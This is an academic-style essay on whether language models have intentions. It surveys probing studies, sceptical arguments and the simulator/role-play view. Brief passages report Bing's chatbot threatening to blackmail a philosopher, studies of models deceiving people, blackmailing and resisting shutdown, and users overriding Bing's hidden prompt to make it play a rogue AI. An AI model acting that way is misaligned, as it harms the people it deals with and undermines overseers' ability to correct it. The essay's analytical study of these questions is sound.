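A system that treats its own random choices as evidence can make errors that *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls delusions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) studies them with a game about opening a padlock, in which part of the code changes every time. A network trained to imitate experts who know the code has to guess the changing digits. Every digit entered in its training data was correct, so it treats its guess as correct too. A chatbot that has made up a detail might similarly continue as if a well-informed author had supplied it.

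### Andreas's case studies

Andreas supported his claims with three earlier studies of networks trained on more realistic text. He used one as an example of intentions, one of beliefs and one of desires.

For intentions, he chose a study of product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit classified film reviews correctly 92% of the time, and using all the units raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated reviews to match, although the negative ones sometimes included praise.

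This is good evidence that the network represented something nobody had labelled and that this representation affected its output. It is weaker evidence about intentions, because sentiment is a property of the review itself, and the unit's value rose and fell with the sentiment of each passage. A reviewer who sincerely dislikes a product and one who only pretends to would affect the unit in the same way.

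Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied beliefs in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, using two transformers, BART and T5, and two kinds of text: instructions for pouring liquids between beakers, and transcripts of text-based adventure games. They used a probe to try to read the state of each object from the activations, including facts that the text only implied, such as that a chest is empty after a player takes out the only thing in it, a key. In the games, the probe recovered the full state of 97% of the objects, compared with 82% for always guessing the most common state. It recovered the complete situation at most 54% of the time in the games and 14% with the beakers.

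To test cause and effect, Li and colleagues took one text in which somebody empties the first beaker and another in which somebody empties the second. They copied the second beaker's activations from the second text into the first, so that both beakers should count as empty. After this change, 58% to 75% of the models' instructions made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 16% to 38% without it. These figures do not support Andreas's stronger claim that the edited models never generated an instruction to pour from the emptied beaker. It is also unclear whose beliefs the activations represented. The probe could distinguish facts that a player hadn't yet discovered from facts that were false, but nobody in these texts held a false belief, so the experiment could not separate what someone believed from what the text had established.

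For desires, Andreas cited *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Lin, Hilton and Evans gave GPT-3 the questions after different introductions. A helpful introduction presented the answers as the work of a Professor Smith, who had been told to research each answer carefully and avoid popular myths. A harmful one gave sample answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist. Andreas reported that the helpful introduction raised the share of true answers from roughly 38% to 58%, while the harmful one lowered it to below 20%.

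The results of Lin and colleagues differ slightly and suggest another interpretation. GPT-3 scored 20.4% for truthfulness with the standard introduction, 12.5% with the harmful one and 58.1% with the helpful one, a gain of about 38 percentage points over the standard. But the helpful introduction also told the professor to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and the researchers counted this reply as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so most of the improvement came from declining to answer. Describing an author's policy clearly changed what the model wrote, but there is little evidence that the model had true answers it would give only when writing as an honest author. The researchers did not examine the model's activations.

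### Later tests of whether networks track hidden causes

In the toy encyclopedia, we could compare the network with an ideal reader, and researchers have since done the same for more complicated processes. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) had already treated learning from examples in a prompt as inference about a hidden concept. Its training text came from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move randomly between unseen states and emit tokens as they go.

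*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains what a predictor of such a process must keep track of. One of the paper's processes repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins midway and sees 0, 1 can work out that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees 1, 0 can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. Both observers should consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next, but they should assign different probabilities to the digit after that.

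The researchers trained small transformers on two harder processes and calculated the probability an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state at each point in the text. For a process with three hidden states, a linear map from the network's activations closely reproduced these beliefs. The match disappeared when they shuffled which beliefs went with which text. In the other process, different beliefs often led to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations followed the differences in belief (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than the differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network kept information that mattered only for predicting later tokens. This is relevant to intentions because an author's aim shapes much more than the next word.

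Good prediction doesn't guarantee such a representation. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some distributions of text, a next-token predictor's final activations can fail to capture the full set of beliefs. When training does produce such a representation, it can have separate parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on text with several independent hidden factors tend to represent each factor separately, even when they have room to represent every combination.

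These processes are far simpler than English. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether similar structures arise for abstract hidden variables in natural language, such as the kind of discourse a passage belongs to. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, took an intermediate approach. While a language model wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea pushed its activations at each token in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. The direction usually stayed the same and occasionally changed to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a smaller network from scratch on this text alone. A probe on the smaller network identified the current direction 57.7% of the time. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and an ideal observer who knew the first model and the rule for changing direction was right 76.2%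 of the time. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the others, reached 52%. Much of the success therefore came from recognising each direction's effect on the text, and a smaller part from learning the order of the ring.

The planted variable affected real English sentences, but it was not an aim or a belief. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studied text produced by human players, training transformers to predict the next character in records of 16 million online chess games. The records did not identify strong and weak players, but a probe of a trained network could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights.

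Karvonen also subtracted the average activations in games by weak players from those in games by strong players, and added the difference to the network's activations while it played against a chess program. On boards that began with 20 random moves, the network's win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. A possible explanation is that random moves resemble weak play, so the network had been predicting more weak play. The result supports both C1 and C2 for skill, a property of authors that affects nearly every move. Skill influences which intentions a player can form and carry out, but it is not itself an intention.

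A network that imitates a weak player can retain information it could use to imitate a strong one. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that receives a player's rating and predicts that player's move. They chose positions where it blundered when given low ratings but found the best move when given high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. The researchers then retrained only the final layer to pick the best move. In the lowest group of ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The result does not bear on C1, because Maia-2 receives the player's rating and doesn't have to infer skill. It does support Andreas's distinction between a network and the agents it imitates, since the network had information that it did not use when imitating a weak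 player.

Current chatbots can often go further and name an individual author. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who had written it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. Success depended heavily on how familiar the model was with the author. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 92% of stories by authors it reported knowing well, but fewer than 2% of texts by authors it reported not knowing at all. Models can do much worse at inferring other attributes. In the case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models misjudged an author's age, and their confidence was poorly calibrated.

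A model that can identify an author on request may not use that information in ordinary prediction. Desai and colleagues did not examine activations, and some of the answers depended on lengthy reasoning. For authors that Claude Fable 5.2 rated only a little familiar, maximum reasoning effort raised its accuracy on Reddit comments from 8% to 38%. But the study shows that ordinary text contains a great deal of information about its author and that large networks have learned to extract it.

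### Text with no intention behind it, and post-training

Andreas acknowledges that his three steps simplify how people write. Emotions and other states of mind also shape a text. People write some things without a particular communicative intention, and automated processes produce others, such as a weather station's hourly readings. The derivation still applies to these texts if we let I stand for any hidden cause, but then the average includes causes that are not intentions. In the model, each utterance also has one author and one intention, whereas an online discussion has several authors, who may change their minds halfway through.

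These complications concern the training text, but post-training changes what the network does with that text. Andreas noted that pretraining produces a model of a whole population of agents, whereas a question-answering system or a chatbot needs to model one specific agent.

In the toy encyclopedia, we could imitate this change by raising the initial probability of an A-type author from 1/3 to 0.98 and giving the other types 0.01 each. An ideal predictor would then begin an article with an A-proposition 98.5% of the time, and nearly all its articles would agree with each other. This would greatly weaken Andreas's reason for denying that the toy network has communicative intent, which was that its samples disagree with each other. The most probable author would still depend on the context. If a user started the article with a B-proposition, the author could not be A-type and would be B-type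 with probability 2/3.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that this kind of arithmetic describes real chatbots well. They wrote the odds of a persona as

log odds given the text = log prior odds + log of the evidence ratio

The evidence ratio is how much more probable the text is from that persona than from the alternative. Bigelow and colleagues gave post-trained models up to 128 sample answers from personas that the models would not normally adopt, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. At first the samples had little effect, then the models' answers shifted quickly to the new persona and levelled off. Adding a suitable vector to the activations moved this curve, as a change in the prior odds would. After fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with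 the models' probabilities on new data. The fit required later examples to count for less than earlier ones, so the models did not follow Bayes's rule strictly. Bigelow and colleagues did not compare models before and after post-training, so treating post-training as a change in the prior odds goes beyond what they tested.

Other findings fit the idea that post-training favours one author. Models later trained to be helpful or follow instructions did better on TruthfulQA than the original GPT-3, though still much worse than people. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* reports that further training on a simulated agent's own output reduced its delusions in the padlock game. The agent's guesses then appear in the training data as guesses, along with their results. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic,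 OpenAI and Google. Each company's models evidently have a recognisable style, but this could come partly from differences in pretraining, and a model could keep the same style without keeping the same aims.

Post-training may also do more than select an author from the existing population. During pretraining, the network's probabilities estimate how real documents continue. When developers then reward correct solutions or responses that people prefer, the probabilities no longer estimate anything about an existing corpus. We can still describe the output as the work of a single author, but possibly one unlike anyone who has written before.

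## The view that language models have no intentions

A network could represent writers' intentions without having any of its own, just as a detective can work out that a thief plans to leave through the cellar without planning to leave that way herself. Sceptics hold that language models do no more than represent intentions, and some think they don't do even that. When a model produces "I'll look for an evening flight", sceptics think that nothing involved in producing the sentence intended to look for a flight or to reassure the traveller.

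Sceptics can also explain why language models seem to have intentions. In a classic experiment, people who watched an animation of simple moving shapes described a chase, a conflict and an escape. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind text because the text resembles what human thought produces, much as people see faces in clouds. They accept that some such attributions could still be correct. Our readiness to see intentions is a reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot has them, but sceptics need a further argument to show that it has none.

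### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and messaging each other through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English and has never seen the islands taps the cable. It is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A reports having built a coconut catapult, the octopus congratulates A, because B used to greet other news that way. But when a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

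Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. These intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants opened. They argue that a system that receives only the expressions cannot learn this relation. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) describe language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as systems that stitch together sequences of words according to how words usually combine. In their view, the resulting text has no communicative intent behind it, and readers supply one because they are used to text written by people.

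The first paper is mainly about meaning and understanding, and the second is mainly about the risks and costs of ever larger language models. As an argument against intentions, the thought they share runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers trained the network only to predict the next token.
2. A trained system has no aims except those its training gave it.
3. Predicting tokens requires no aim concerning what the text is about, such as finding a flight.
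4. So a language model has no such aims.

The octopus is an odd illustration of this, because it does have aims. In the story, it cuts the cable because it is lonely. But it doesn't know what A's words are about, so it can't use them to help A with the bear.

The octopus also had little to learn from, since it overheard just two castaways. A model's training text contains a great deal about bears, sticks and self-defence, and current chatbots readily give advice on all of them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare the octopus to people who don't know that water is H₂O, and who therefore lack part of the concept but still have the rest. Piantadosi and Hill add that language models, unlike parrots, have rich and structured internal states that cause their output, and they think large models probably do an implicit form of planning.

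The second premise comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. Inferring aims from what a process selects for gives absurd results about people. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, but when Maya goes to lunch on Sunday, she aims to see her friend. A sceptic can answer that the two cases differ. Evolution selected animals for what they did in the world, so it is unsurprising that they have aims about food and company, whereas pretraining selects a network for matching text.

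Training a model to match text can still favour internal states that track the world. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which writers mention in many languages and under descriptions such as San Francisco's most famous landmark. A network that connects these mentions to one internal state can better predict the text that follows them, so training favours the connection. Researchers found such a state in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and it responded even to pictures of the bridge. Andreas made a similar case for states that track what an author intends. But a state that tracks an intention need not itself be an intention, and Beckmann and Queloz stress that a network learns a distinction only if it improves its predictions. Post-training is a greater difficulty for the sceptic, because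 it rewards a model's outputs for something other than matching existing text.

### What training selects for

Philosophers care about how a state arose because its history can explain why it has a function, even one it sometimes fails to perform. For example, a certain state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly goes past, and sometimes when a bee does. If the state were about whatever caused it, it would be about flies-or-bees, and the frog could never be wrong. A common solution is that evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so its function is to detect flies, and a frog that mistakes a bee for a fly has made an error.

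Pretraining selects internal states that help a language model predict tokens, which seems to give those states functions concerning only text. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that post-training can add functions concerning the world. When developers reward factually accurate answers, post-training selects internal states that contribute to accuracy, and a state selected in this way has the function of representing some fact correctly.

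An intention has a different function, which the philosopher Iwan Williams calls directive in an interview for AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*. For example, an intention to put beer in the fridge leads a person to change what is in the fridge. "Directive" describes what a state does, and a state may direct output even if training did not select it to do so. When Anthropic's researchers artificially amplified the Golden Gate Bridge state, Claude 3 Sonnet kept bringing up the bridge, although training had not selected the state to have this effect. Beckmann and Queloz recount that the model even named the bridge when someone asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's.

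Few people would call the amplified state an intention, since it pushed the model towards the bridge whatever the user wanted. But it shows that a state can direct output without having been selected to do so. If only a state's present effect matters, the argument from training is much weaker, because it concerns how the model's states arose. If an intention must have been selected for its role, the question is whether training ever selects states for what the output brings about.

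Pretraining does not reward a network for influencing what it reads next. Each new prediction starts from the real document, whatever the network predicted before, so a network that could steer a text towards easier words would gain nothing by it. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) distinguishes agents from other learning systems on similar grounds. In supervised learning, which includes pretraining, a system learns to give the right output for each input. In reinforcement learning, it tries out outputs and receives rewards. Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning its usefulness in bringing about later inputs that allow the system to do well.

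Suppose a traveller asks for a flight but forgets to name the departure airport. A base model might continue with the question "Where are you flying from?" because human travel agents often ask it. Now suppose that developers reward a model at the end of each conversation if the traveller has a suitable booking. The question itself is not rewarded, but it prompts the traveller to add the airport to the model's next input, which makes the reward more likely. Training therefore strengthens the model's tendency to produce the question.

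Post-training often takes less account of later effects than this. If people compare single responses, they can credit a question for the traveller's answer only to the extent that they foresee that answer. Within a response, however, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that writes out a calculation before answering can be rewarded for an answer that the calculation made possible.

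In a later version of the test (2025), Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select actions that help achieve a goal over several steps. According to Millière and Buckner, many agents built on language models arguably pass, particularly those trained on human preferences or equipped with a memory. Butlin sets a higher standard for having desires, which requires a system to use its goals in practical reasoning and to have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built on language models fall short because designers specify their goals. Being given a goal matters less for intentions, since an employee can intend to book a flight simply because her manager told her to.

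Butlin also thinks, in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, that systems which search ahead using a model of their environment have a form of agency we can reasonably call acting for reasons. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the product of training by reward as a policy, a mapping from inputs to probabilities of outputs. Such training does not guarantee that the policy searches ahead.

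Animals pass Butlin's test easily, since they learn from the results of what they do. A system that learned everything by acting would pass too, and it would have direct experience of things like the sticks and the bear. The argument from training is therefore most convincing for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Current assistants have also been trained with rewards, so a sceptic has to show that the rewards did not give them aims.

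### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models cannot be morally responsible, partly because a program that draws "flight" and not "train" from a model's probabilities has not decided that a flight would be better. In Keshet's view, responsibility requires actions that express an agent's commitments, which is why we blame someone who deliberately deceives another person but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. To be committed, an agent must have states that are meaningful to it and be able to regard its actions as its own, as when a woman who intends to keep a promise later recognises that she has kept or broken it.

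Keshet argues that a language model has neither capacity. It computes probabilities learned from data, and a sampling procedure draws the output from them. Sampling makes the output vary but does not make the model its author. Keshet takes the same view of models that reason at length before answering. Such a model may produce several solutions and select the most common one, but it does not endorse that solution as the one best supported by reasons.

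If intentions are commitments, this argument seems to count against them too, but Keshet means more by commitment than Bratman does. For Bratman, an intention settles what to do, excludes conflicting options and resists reconsideration. The single-minded agent that Rao and Georgeff described for air traffic control does much of this without any awareness that its intentions are its own. Keshet also requires that an agent be able to answer for what it does. A cat stalking a bird probably can't regard its actions as its own to answer for, and neither can a baby reaching for a biscuit. Keshet can easily deny that they are morally responsible, but it would be much harder to deny that the cat intends to catch the bird.

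The point about sampling is less decisive than it seems, because a model could have intentions even if it doesn't choose through the random draw. If a model has anything like an intention, we should look for it in the computation that made "flight" more probable than "bus". That computation still takes place when the temperature is close to zero and the draw hardly matters. Chance can also play a part in human decisions. Someone who can't choose between two equally good restaurants may toss a coin, then book a table, tell her friend and stop reading menus. The coin did not commit her, but she treated the question as settled after the toss. We can likewise ask what an instance does once the word "flight" is part of its text.

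Keshet says that a mapping from inputs to probable outputs fully describes a model. In principle, we could describe a brain in a similar way, as a mapping from its current state and sensory input to probable movements. If such a description ruled out choice, people would never choose either. Keshet accepts that a free action can have causes, and says that people differ from models because they respond to reasons. But if the traveller adds that the lunch is cancelled, a model may well suggest an earlier flight. Keshet would answer that the model reacts to the words without recognising the cancelled lunch as a reason.

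Some of the evidence for this view is weak. Keshet says that developers use sampling only after training. This is true of pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model samples whole responses and the training procedure adjusts its weights according to their rewards. Keshet also observes that a model may write in one context that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. But two instances may have written these texts, each without any record of what the other wrote. A single instance that dropped its own aims for no reason would be better evidence, and experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

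Systems that learn by acting often sample their actions at random too, so learning by acting would not by itself resolve the objection about sampling. Much of Keshet's case depends instead on the claim that nothing is meaningful to a language model, and that claim has a longer history.

### Borrowed meaning

Keshet distinguishes intrinsic intentionality from derived intentionality. When a woman looks into a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought is intrinsically about a dog, and if there is no dog she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only derived intentionality. It is about the temperature only because people designed it and read it that way, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. On this view, language models are like the thermometer, because their words are about things only thanks to the people who wrote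 the training text and those who read the output.

This concerns intentionality, and a further step connects it to intentions. An intention to look for a flight has to be about flights. If the model's states are about flights only because people interpret them that way, the model has no intention of its own, just as a shopping list doesn't intend to buy butter.

Keshet draws on two older arguments. In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book for matching symbols, without understanding a word. He concluded that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. Ten years later Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get meaning from other symbols alone. His example was a person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary, which defines each word using other Chinese words.

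A system can produce meaningful text without intending anything. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider the idea that language models are like photocopiers and printing presses. A photocopied letter is about whatever the original was about, and they argue that even new sentences can inherit their meaning from human text. New names are harder to explain this way. A model can draw a picture with typed characters and invent names for its parts. No earlier author used those names for those parts, so it seems that something must have intended each name to stand for its part. As Millière and Buckner report, Lederman and Mahowald allow that models could have such intentions if attributing them best explains what the models do.

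The main weakness of the argument is the step from a model's words to its internal states. Marks on a page or screen always get their meaning from elsewhere. This is true even of the words the traveller typed, and he certainly had intentions. So a model's output can have derived meaning even if the model has intentions. The sceptic has to show that a model's activations are about things only because people interpret them. But only a few researchers with probes read activations the way we read a thermometer, and the activations affect the output whether or not anyone interprets them.

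Whether activations are about anything depends on what makes a state represent something. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine the main theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy their key conditions. On theories based on selection, an internal state can also misrepresent something. Millière and Buckner describe how to test for this in a model that wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb. A probe may show that the activations registered the subject as plural. If researchers change only this to singular and the model then produces the correct verb, they have some evidence that a misrepresentation caused the error. The test needs a theory of what the state is supposed to register, and its example concerns grammar, so it would not by itself show that any state is about flights.

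Nobody chose the evolutionary selection that shaped human brains, so it came from outside, as training does for a language model. A sceptic who denied that models have intentions on this ground would have to deny that people have them too. People also borrow meanings from one another. Saul Kripke argued that a speaker can refer to someone she knows almost nothing about, because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to those who first gave it. Most people borrow the name "Aristotle" in this way and can still intend to read him, so borrowing meanings does not rule out having intentions.

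Keshet's remaining requirement is that a state be meaningful for the system itself. If this means that the system must consciously grasp what its state is about, the argument is now about consciousness, and it must allow that someone can intend to fly home on Sunday even while fast asleep. If it means something else, the sceptic still has to say what a machine would need to meet the requirement.

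Harnad's argument does not exclude animals, which see and touch the things around them, and it would not exclude a system that learned words together with seeing and acting. Keshet thinks current models with image and sound inputs do not yet qualify, because text dominates their processing and they describe things that are not there. Searle's argument also applies to robots. He held that the program of a robot with a camera and arms would still only manipulate symbols, whereas human and animal brains have causal powers that no program has merely by being a program.

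### Understanding minds and causes

A much narrower kind of scepticism leaves open whether a model can intend to look for a flight and denies that it can intend to reassure the traveller. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models cannot form intentions about mental states, because they don't understand causes. The argument has six steps:

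1. No system can learn what causes what from purely statistical data unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
2. Language models learn from such data and start without causal assumptions.
3. To understand beliefs, desires and intentions, a system must grasp a theory of how they cause one another and cause behaviour.
4. So language models have no concept of mental states, and can't form intentions about them.
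5. Performing a speech act requires an intention about the hearer's mental states, such as Grice described.
6. So language models perform no speech acts.

The first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think this is because droughts led people to pray and also tended to come before rain, not because prayer causes rain.

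Some invented numbers show why records of prayer and rain can't decide between these explanations. Suppose that half of all months are dry. In a dry month the church prays with a probability of 0.8, and rain follows with a probability of 0.6. In other months both probabilities are 0.2. The prayers themselves have no effect. Dry months then make up 80% of the months with prayers, so

P(rain | prayer) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

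compared with 0.28 for months without prayers. Now suppose a bishop orders prayers every month, whatever the weather. Only half of these months will be dry, so

P(rain | do(prayer)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

Pearl's expression "do" marks an intervention. The probability of rain under this intervention is the same as the overall probability of rain, so the bishop's order achieves nothing. Suppose instead that prayer raised the probability of rain from 0.28 to 0.52, and that the church prayed in a randomly chosen half of all months. The records of prayer and rain would show the same frequencies as before, but the bishop's order would work.

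For the third step, Tiehen uses a toy theory with three clauses: bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone who had never heard of pain or anxiety could learn from this theory that they are whichever two states fill these places, but only if she already understood the word "causes".

Models nevertheless do well on tests of reasoning about minds. In one problem, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 answered correctly that she would look in the original folder. Street and colleagues gave models and adults questions with six levels of thoughts about thoughts. GPT-4 got 93% right and the adults got 82%.

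Tiehen suggests that models do this without understanding minds. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as the word "crying". A child has to infer that Joanna is in pain, whereas a network can learn from text how words such as "pain" and "believes" go together with other words. Tiehen adds that a system that really understood minds would constantly use that understanding to plead, threaten or bargain for what it wanted. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, but it took no further steps and seemed to have no goal.

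Text does not always describe mental states so explicitly. A guest who writes "Bring earplugs" mentions none of her beliefs or desires, and according to Andreas, a network has to infer them to predict her next sentence. Shai and colleagues found that small transformers track hidden states that never appear in their data. This finding weakens Tiehen's explanation of the test results, but it does not refute Pearl's claim, because a network can estimate a hidden state from statistics alone, without being able to predict what would happen if someone changed it.

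The second step is more doubtful. Unlike a table of prayers and rain, a model's training text contains explanations, instructions and the results of experiments, written by people who understood causes. For example, a report that praying on randomly chosen days made no difference to rainfall gives the result of an intervention. The impossibility result concerns data without causal information, so it doesn't settle whether a model can learn about causes from this text. Tiehen could still answer that a network learns only how the word "cause" is used with other words. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic about language models' grasp of causes, and mostly works out what follows if Pearl is right. Tiehen also sets aside the rival theory that people understand others by using their own minds to simulate them.

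If the argument succeeds, it may prove more than Tiehen wants. Someone who looks for a flight as a means of getting the traveller home must have some understanding that the search will help to do so. A system with no understanding of causes could hardly plan in this sense, whether or not its plans concerned minds. Tiehen mentions Pearl's suggestion that most animals also grasp only statistical associations. If so, a chimpanzee that pokes a stick into a termite nest to get food has no idea that the stick helps. Tiehen says it isn't obvious that Pearl is right about animals. The argument doesn't apply to humans because they are thought to start life with some causal assumptions.

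Models trained by acting are better placed to learn about causes. When a model samples several responses to the same request and people rate them, chance decides which response each rating follows. This makes the ratings a small experiment on what people like, with no confounding factor like the drought. They therefore carry information about causes that the Murcia records lack. Pearl would still require some causal assumptions to interpret them, and Tiehen notes that giving a model a robot's arms would not guarantee that it understood causes.

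Tiehen says that regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be far better evidence that a model understands minds than any test score. He mentions one study of apparent deception and leaves the matter to further research. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) cites studies in which models deceived people, resorted to blackmail and resisted being shut down. If these findings hold up, they remove much of the support for the claim that models don't use an understanding of minds. A sceptic could still say that a model which writes a blackmail threat is continuing a story about someone who would make one.

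## The view that the intentions belong to a simulated character

A novelist can write a convincing blackmail letter without wanting to blackmail anyone, because the letter expresses a character's intentions. Some researchers think we should understand a language model's text in the same way. On this view, the helpful assistant portrayed in the text intends to look for an evening flight, and the network has no intentions of its own. Unlike a thoroughgoing sceptic, someone who holds this view can still use words such as "intends" and "lies" of the character.

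### Role-play and simulators

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain how people turn a base model into a chatbot. Before the user's first message, software inserts a hidden text, written like a play script, that describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The network then continues the script, and the most plausible continuation is what someone fitting that description would say. The user's messages add to the description and can override it. This is how users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot got it to play a rejected lover and a rogue AI. Shanahan and colleagues think "it is role-play all the way down", so they deny that such episodes expose a hidden agenda.

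An actor usually knows his part before the play starts, but a base model has no fixed part, so Shanahan and colleagues prefer a second picture. They take it from *Simulators*, a 2022 LessWrong essay by a writer known as Janus. In this picture, the network is a simulator, and the characters it can produce are simulacra. As with the authors in Andreas's weighted average, many characters fit the text at any moment, and each new token makes some of them less likely. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs, goals and agency, but the simulator has none of these.

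### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues support this picture with a parlour game. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and then asks yes-or-no questions. When the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. This could not happen if the chatbot had settled on an object at the start.

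A small version of the game shows why the player has to regenerate the reply. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 8, and the answers are yes to "Is it even?" and no to "Is it above 4?" Someone who picked a number at random beforehand gives these answers if her number is 2 or 4, which has a probability of 2/8 = 1/4. Someone who picked no number can imitate her by giving each answer with a probability equal to the share of remaining numbers that fit it. He says yes with probability 4/8 and then no with probability 2/4, which also makes 1/4. At the end, each of them is equally likely to name 2 or 4. The difference shows only if we rewind the game to just before the end and replay it several times. She names the same number every time, while he names 2 about half the time and 4 the other half.

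In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) simulated both kinds of host in a game with five-digit numbers. The guesser needed an average of 5.92 guesses against either kind.

A language model is in the second player's position, because its activations depend only on its weights and the text so far. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two models ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run with that reply had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When later asked for the choice, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. When the text instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave 8 a probability of about 99.9%.

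This rules out a choice that varies between runs, but a network might still settle on the same number every time. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a test that covers this possibility too. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, and in separate trials asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has exactly one number in mind and answers honestly, then

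P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the models the sum was below 0.05, meaning they denied nearly every number. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, mostly by saying yes to 7, which looks like a settled choice. But the same model scored 2.18 when it had three numbers to choose from and 0.08 when it had twenty.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked the supposed choice through whole games. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which of ten options it had selected. They set the temperature to zero where they could. GPT-4o's answer changed at 43% of turns when the options were numbers and 23% when they were not, and it changed at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues describe this as a drift in the model's internal beliefs. Shkolnikov offers a simpler explanation, that the model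 had made no earlier choice and each question produced a fresh answer. In Shkolnikov's experiments, the changes almost disappeared once the text contained a choice.

Contradictions between a model's answers are weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions per game about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than a cat, and the model contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. It still contradicted itself in 79% of games when they told it the object at every step. Many of the contradictions must therefore have come from mistakes in comparing objects.

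### Hidden reasoning

Shanahan and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the chatbot could avoid this problem by recording its object in a monologue that the user doesn't see. Reasoning models write such monologues, but the software around them often deletes each one before the next turn.

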